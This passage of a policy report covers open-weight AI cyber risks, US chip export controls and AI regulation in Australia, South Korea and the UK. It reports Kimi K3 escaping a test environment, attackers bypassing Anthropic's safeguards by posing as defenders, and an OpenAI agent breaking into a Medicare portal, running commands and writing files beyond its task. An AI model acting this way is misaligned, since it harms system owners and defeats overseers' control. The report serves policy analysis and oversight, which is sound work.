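The first test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a recent, real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack by passing a series of milestones. An early milestone is crashing the program, and the last is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June. Kimi K3 did not reach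 the last milestone on any task, while the best closed models reached it on 20 tasks on average.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and then works alone.

| Result on the simulated network | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
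| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7, for the two best |

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, so the best open model had improved by six steps in about a month. It was still well short of the closed models.

Several features of the tests make Kimi K3 look more dangerous than it would be in practice. The simulated network had no defenders, the testers did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers had built in a path for the attack. However, the comparison with closed models makes Kimi K3 look less dangerous than it is relative to them, because the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

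The samples were also small. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. An attacker can also try again, so a rate of one in ten is not reassuring. At that rate, seven independent attempts would have a 52 per cent chance of producing at least one success. On a real network, though, each failure would give the owner another chance to notice the attack.

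Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 also broke out of an AISI test environment, though it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

Before the model's weights were public, the two institutes had shown what it could do, but neither could delay publication. Only the Chinese government had direct authority over Moonshot. The company then published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

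### After publication

Chinese officials could have ordered Moonshot not to release the file, but once it was released, such an order would have applied only to the company's own copy. The licence sets conditions, but criminals will ignore them, and Moonshot cannot see how people use the copies they download.

Removing the safeguards takes far less computing power than the original training. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusal, and someone with the weights can train it further on examples of complying with such requests.

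The company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this with a downloaded model. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive, but Anthropic was still running the service and could close their accounts.

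A state keeps some influence through hardware and criminal law. Just holding Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes in memory takes at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which costs $105 an hour at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. That would deter most amateurs but not an organised gang. A government can make cloud companies check who is renting such clusters and can prosecute people who attack others, but only within its own jurisdiction.

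### What a lag of four months buys

A rule that binds only closed models keeps a capability away from attackers only until an open model matches it. AISI compared two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones on narrow cyber tasks and on simulated networks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap had narrowed during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the measurements are AISI's. A reasonable working estimate is that open models lag closed ones by about four months overall and by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

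Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw they report. Some then wait another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If a closed model finds a flaw on its first day, that cycle ends on day 120, when a four-month lag runs out. A seven-month lag leaves another 90 days, which matters to hospitals and factories that cannot update their machines quickly.

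The number of flaws also matters. Suppose a new model finds 10,000 serious flaws at once, and software makers can together repair 50 a day. If an equivalent open model is available four months later, attackers can use it to look for the 4,000 flaws that remain. Repairing all 10,000 would take 200 days, slightly less than a seven-month lag between the two models.

These gains depend on defenders having the closed model while attackers do not. If a rule shuts everyone out, defenders cannot use the lag to repair anything. A restriction that outlasts the lag is no better, because it then mainly keeps out law-abiding customers, who will not always want to switch to the open equivalent.

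The lag between Chinese and American models changes over time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months and an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, partly because of the latest American restriction on chips and partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

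People familiar with the plans of Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that Z.ai had intended to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now release it in early 2027 or later, partly because of the defences against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). They also said Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation.

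If these accounts are right, controls on a closed model can slow the open models that would have copied it. A government could then gain more time by requiring closed services to detect distillation than by delaying their release.

### The dispute over open weights

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that within two weeks of Kimi K3's release, people in Silicon Valley were arguing over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models.

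Open weights appeal to a dependent state because nobody can switch them off. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says Indian businesses similarly gain more control over their data and running costs. Open models also help defenders who are not on an American company's list of trusted partners.

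This independence has limits. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones, but warn that the hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume. A country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it indefinitely, but its access to Kimi K4 will depend on Moonshot and on Beijing's export rules.

The argument against publishing models is that nobody can then monitor or stop their misuse. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. That shows criminals find open models useful, but not that the attacks would have failed without them. Developers have also become concerned. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

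An American ban would do little about that harm, because it would restrict American businesses and cloud companies while attackers kept their copies. A government has better reason to keep an unfamiliar model out of its own sensitive systems, which it can do without a general ban.

A decision before publication could achieve more if it were based on what the model can do. In July the joint assessment gave some support for releasing Kimi K3, since closed models were far better at attacking. The same test would justify delay if an open model could reliably take over its targets while software makers were still repairing the flaws. Z.ai set a modest precedent with GLM-5.3 by warning affected organisations before publishing, although it decided for itself when they had had enough time.

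## Export controls on AI chips

Nobody could recall Kimi K3 after Moonshot published it, but the chips used to train such a model are physical goods that customs officers can stop. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. American export law covers foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so Washington can restrict chips that never enter the United States.

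Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, draws up to 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average demand of 60,000 American homes. But training DeepSeek's V3 in about two months would have taken only 2,000 of them, drawing about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. Chips are therefore a strong point of control for the largest training runs and a weaker one for everything else.

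### From the first rule to the diffusion framework

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rule covered chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly.

A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance density, to stop buyers from getting the same power from a larger number of small chips (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). The new rule also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, and covered more countries, because officials had seen Chinese firms obtain chips through third countries. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s,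 a version Nvidia had sold legally before this change, so the model's success is poor evidence that the later rule failed. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

The most ambitious rule was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries.

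| Group | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No limit on quantity |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licence needed; officials would normally refuse |
| All other countries | Licence or exemption needed; a default cap of 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s |

A government in the third group could double its cap by giving Washington security commitments. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per customer were exempt. Large cloud companies could get a single approval to build data centres in many countries, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

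The framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes the aim as ensuring strict security wherever companies stored these weights abroad. The framework exempted published weights, whereas China's October 2026 proposal would require companies to obtain a licence before publishing the weights of the largest models.

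The framework would have made it harder to route chips through third countries, but it offended many of the governments whose help is needed to stop this. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Earlier that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

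### Licences to sell to China

The new administration was inconsistent about direct sales as well. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. In July the company said officials had promised it licences, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's CEO says it has US approval*. In August the government agreed to allow such sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

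In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers. Under a January 2026 rule, officials decide on each application instead of usually refusing. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Buyers must also screen out unauthorised remote users. The US government collects 25 per cent when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

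Supporters of selling Nvidia's H200 to China say the chip is less advanced than the latest ones, and that selling it could slow China's drive to make its own. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Some former officials also object to the government earning money from its own security decisions.

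The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. By May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If each of Alibaba's 75,000 chips did 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about six weeks. That run would be about five times the estimated size of the largest Chinese one.

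None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Beijing may have contributed to the delay, because Chinese officials had considered limiting imports and requiring buyers to invest in domestic chips too. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that very few of the chips had been delivered, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The licences show how much computing power Washington was willing to let China buy, but they added little to what Chinese laboratories had.

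### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became a major Nvidia customer. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so.

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the account of the case that the Commerce and Justice departments gave in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

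The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that it then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions. They have not published a finding.

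On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American goods, and officials usually refuse to grant one. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the filing cited a "significant risk" that the firms were involved in diverting chips or would become involved. The listing therefore does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

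Other inquiries have not settled the matter either. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, but that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country. Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found too little evidence that she had committed offences, but warned her for playing down her role. Investigations continue in all three countries.

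Whatever those inquiries find, the government was slow. Commerce listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia cut it off, and had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. Officials sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since the inspection. In July the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks had said this was the longest Commerce had gone in more than a decade without adding a Chinese company to the list. He accused the president of using export controls as a bargaining chip with China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

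The listing's reach is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noted that it lacks a footnote that normally extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. Because nearly all Nvidia's AI chips come from Taiwan, he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. BIS replied that selling advanced AI chips to Megaspeed without a licence is now illegal, wherever the chips are made. Tom's Hardware largely agrees with BIS, because a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips worldwide. It sees a possible gap only for weaker chips.

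### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer could rent restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore instead of smuggling them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the customer received no hardware, software or technology. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now restricts such remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explain the rule.

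1. A company that exports advanced chips to a foreign data centre must find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including who owns or controls them.
2. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies, or those from other embargoed countries, more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Data centres that share their workloads count as one.
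3. If the data centre cannot or will not supply the information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.
4. A data centre that already serves such customers on this scale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. One that takes them on later needs authorisation first, even if its chips are already installed.

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of an online shop, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

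Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s. On that many chips, DeepSeek's V3 would have taken about five months to train, and a 10^26-operation run would take 12 years at the rate assumed above for H200s. The limit rules out frontier training but allows training of smaller models. Because BIS counts unconnected data centres separately, a Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips in each of many separate data centres. These chips would not help it train one very large model, but the company could use them to serve many users.

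The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence to buy chips that an American rival can install in the same town without one. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with exemptions for approved firms.

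WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote use, but Congress has not passed the bill. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised much the same question about remote use. A successful court challenge would reopen the rental route.

### How many chips get through

Every estimate of chip smuggling is indirect, but prosecutions provide a minimum. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, the United States had charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars corresponds to about 33,000 chips. Prosecutors in Singapore have brought charges over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at the usual eight per server, but they have not shown that those servers reached China.

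Trade records are harder to interpret. Buyers in Singapore accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's billed sales, but chips shipped there brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to a senior Singaporean official cited in the Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. The gap could have an innocent explanation, because a multinational can pay through its Singapore office for chips that it installs legally in Europe or America.

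The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is too wide, and the public evidence behind it too incomplete, to show whether smuggling has since grown or shrunk. As a rough comparison, BIS approved about six times the median for legal sale in the six months to May 2026.

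### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Huang has said that the restrictions have not slowed China, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the small gap between Chinese and American models partly supports his claim. The controls have also encouraged Chinese firms to develop their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says Huawei's Ascend 910C is still behind Nvidia's products but increasingly serviceable.

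However, some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are short of chips. They probably would not have wanted 3.4 million American chips if domestic ones met their needs, although they may have inflated some orders because they expected cuts. Moonshot reportedly depends on computing power abroad, and many Chinese models are designed to use computing power sparingly.

These methods measure different things. A comparison of model capabilities captures the combined effect of chips, better training methods and distillation. Company insiders may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a delay. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Most plausibly, the controls have reduced the scale at which Chinese laboratories can work, which has delayed them by some months but not kept them out of the field.

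### Inspectors and transit states

BIS had a budget of about $190 million in fiscal year 2024 for all its export controls, which also cover goods such as machine tools and missile parts. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of its less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. Some members of Congress want to increase the bureau's budget, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The administration says its penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold over its predecessor's. Large fines may deter exporters, but they do not show what share of illegal shipments the bureau catches.

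The November rule deals with the shortage of inspectors partly by making exporters and data centres check their own customers. This costs the government less but relies on companies that profit from each sale. Huang told the Senate that smuggled chips had passed to "our customers' customers' customer", and suppliers seldom have records of buyers that far down the chain.

American agents also need help from other governments to inspect premises abroad. In February 2025 Singapore's police raided 22 sites after an anonymous tip and charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users. Singapore prosecutes breaches of its own laws, but its law minister, K Shanmugam, said it has "no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The police could trace the servers to Malaysia but did not know whether they had gone further. By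 November 2026 the case involved five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Malaysia has required permits to export or tranship advanced American AI chips since July 2025. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors could compare the two figures. A site that imported 10,000 H100s should draw at least 7 megawatts when they are all busy, so if it never draws more than 2, some of the chips may be idle or may have been moved elsewhere.

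The United States has threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give transit states a strong reason to cooperate, but also make them pay to enforce a policy that they did not choose and that Washington has repeatedly reversed.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip could also report its own location. In one version, a trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives within 2 milliseconds of the message being sent must come from less than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a computer in Singapore in under 26 milliseconds. The method cannot prove that a chip is far away, because a congested network also delays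 an answer.

The Chip Security Act would make BIS require a mechanism of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland says in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the package would also block sales to China of the generation of chips after the H200 for at least 18 months and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. As of early December, none of these measures had become law.

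An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps not feasible. Nvidia now says it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's identity and location for government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not said what will happen to customers that refuse.

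Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would accept periodic inspections as sufficient. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating hardware before they arrive, or borrow chips to replace missing ones. That version would also give BIS up to a year to impose the first requirement.

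Some buyers fear that a tracking function could let Washington spy on their chips or disable them. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20, and the company denied there were any. A chip that only responds to location requests need not reveal its owner's data, but a foreign government would want to verify that for itself.

A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from the internet. The authorities would notice that it had stopped reporting its location, but perhaps only after it had reached China, and they could do little to get it back. Chips sold before location reporting became mandatory might never report. Even if a chip correctly reports that it is in Malaysia, a developer in Beijing may be using it remotely, so inspectors would also need the data centre's customer records.

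## Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom: capable states that depend on foreign developers

Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom have experienced regulators, independent courts and strong universities, but they depend on companies under American or Chinese law for the most capable AI models. South Korea has its own developers, but they trail the leaders. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, all three countries lost access to both models overnight.

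At that point South Korea had a law, Britain had a team of expert testers, and Australia still relied on voluntary standards. A week later an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare, kept an old website where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. In June OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare site.

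OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or kept its access.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
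| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident, after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, informs the national cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
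| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Services Australia then took five days to confirm the flaw and close the site. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened this period by at most 26 days, while monitoring the agent as it ran could have shortened it by far more.

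Australian officials were slow too. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the email a day and a half later. They rated the incident low-impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only after a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

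### The October hearing

Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

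OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests. Kwon said this had allowed the company to report another intrusion, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but OpenAI introduced the monitoring voluntarily and could stop it.

Governments are far from being able to search for older incidents themselves. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records. Australia had pledged A$29.9 million to set up its AI Safety Institute, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. That would fund OpenAI's review for about six weeks. More money would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI holds the records and no Australian agency had a right to see them.

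The number of websites the agents entered is less clear. In September, Marles said the agents' visits to three other sites appeared normal and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, the company had confirmed that agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state websites.

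### Laws that did not fit

Australia already requires organisations to report some data breaches. But according to OAIC's *Identifying eligible data breaches*, guidance from the Australian privacy regulator, the scheme covers only personal information that an organisation must protect under the Privacy Act. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal information. The duty to report also falls on the organisation that held the data, so it would have applied to Services Australia, which did not know about the breach, and not to OpenAI.

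Criminal law has a different weakness, the need to prove intent or knowledge. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, points out that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can have neither. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had them, even though its operators may not have ordered or foreseen what the agent did. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* identifies another possible offence, unauthorised modification of data. The agent wrote a test file, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company knew the change was unauthorised.

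No court is likely to test these arguments soon. Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action.

### Australia's plans for 2027

Experts had warned about the gap a year earlier. A 2025 press release for a survey of 64 specialists said no Australian regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models (EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*). In July 2026, before it knew about the breach, the government stopped relying on voluntary standards and promised mandatory ones (White & Case's *Australian AI Update*).

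On 10 November it announced what these would require of frontier developers. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that any such company wishing to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep its models secure throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
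- publish its safety and security framework;
- adapt as the government updates its standards.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would test the models. The government has not published a draft bill, a threshold for which models count, or a start date. It expects to introduce the law in 2027.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review of the breach. One is that agencies consider a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would be guilty if its model did harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The government has so far agreed only to consider the offence, although some headlines announced new criminal penalties. The offence would remove the difficulty that Hattie describes, since prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. They would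 instead argue about which steps are reasonable, and there is little settled practice for agents that behave unexpectedly.

Another open question is how to treat a company that reports its own failure. Lawyers will advise saying as little as possible if a report can be used as evidence for a fine, but immunity would let a careless company avoid punishment just by reporting. The review recommends exploring some protection for those who report, but the government has not said how much.

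In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asks where the plan provides for the people who would do the testing. The question is fair, since the European AI Office has struggled to fill similar posts even with a larger budget.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act without waiting for an incident, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, but it also requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and it sets stricter duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring.

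The developer of a frontier model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on what it has done. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government's implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how serious its risks are.

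When the act took effect, officials said they knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all the conditions. The largest American models may meet them now, but their developers rarely publish training compute, so the ministry would need the companies' own figures or an outside estimate to check. The largest Chinese models appear to have used about a fifth of the threshold compute. If so, the strongest open-weight models fall outside the rules, although South Koreans can download them freely.

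A foreign company with no office in South Korea must name a local representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative deals with the ministry on safety matters, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. This gives officials a designated contact under the jurisdiction of Korean courts. OpenAI had a team in Australia when it sent its email to a public inbox, but no law had made anyone there answerable to the government for the safety of its models.

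The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion brings in about every 30 seconds. A company can be fined for failing to tell users that a product uses AI, failing to name a representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only after the ministry has investigated and issued an order. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines will not begin before late January 2027.

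The act is still useful. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation without the company's consent. The government can lower the threshold by decree, but raising the fine would take a new vote in parliament.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Its staff test whether a model can break into networks or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and how easily users can get past its safeguards.

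Its published work shows expertise. It found several ways around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and, with its American counterpart, assessed Kimi K3 within a week of the model's launch. Other parts of the British government also have relevant skills. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by the National Cyber Security Centre, which found that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

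The institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission once the weights are public, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with both institutes as "voluntary agreements". A developer can therefore decide which version to provide, how long the testers have it, whether to switch off its safeguards for them, and what to do about any alarming results.

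*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says the institute has no statutory power and that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a House of Commons committee on business and science listed ten gaps, including the lack of any duty to report incidents or near misses. The Commons committee wants a new regulator that could pause dangerous training and tests, prohibit a launch and suspend a service.

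Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but in office it has emphasised economic growth. Asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get legal powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Individual members of parliament have introduced bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*), but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

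Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, because the health regulator understands hospitals, but it works badly for a dangerous ability that comes with the model. Greg Sadler, lead author of the Australian survey, compares making businesses responsible for such risks to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

A better argument for leaving the institute without powers is that developers may show their weaknesses more freely to testers who cannot punish them. A legal right of access could also lead company lawyers to hand over only what the law demands. The Commons committee tries to address this by keeping the regulator separate from the institute. But companies would know that a bad test result could still reach the regulator, so the separation can preserve only some of the present openness.

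### The same breach in Seoul or London

| | Australia | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
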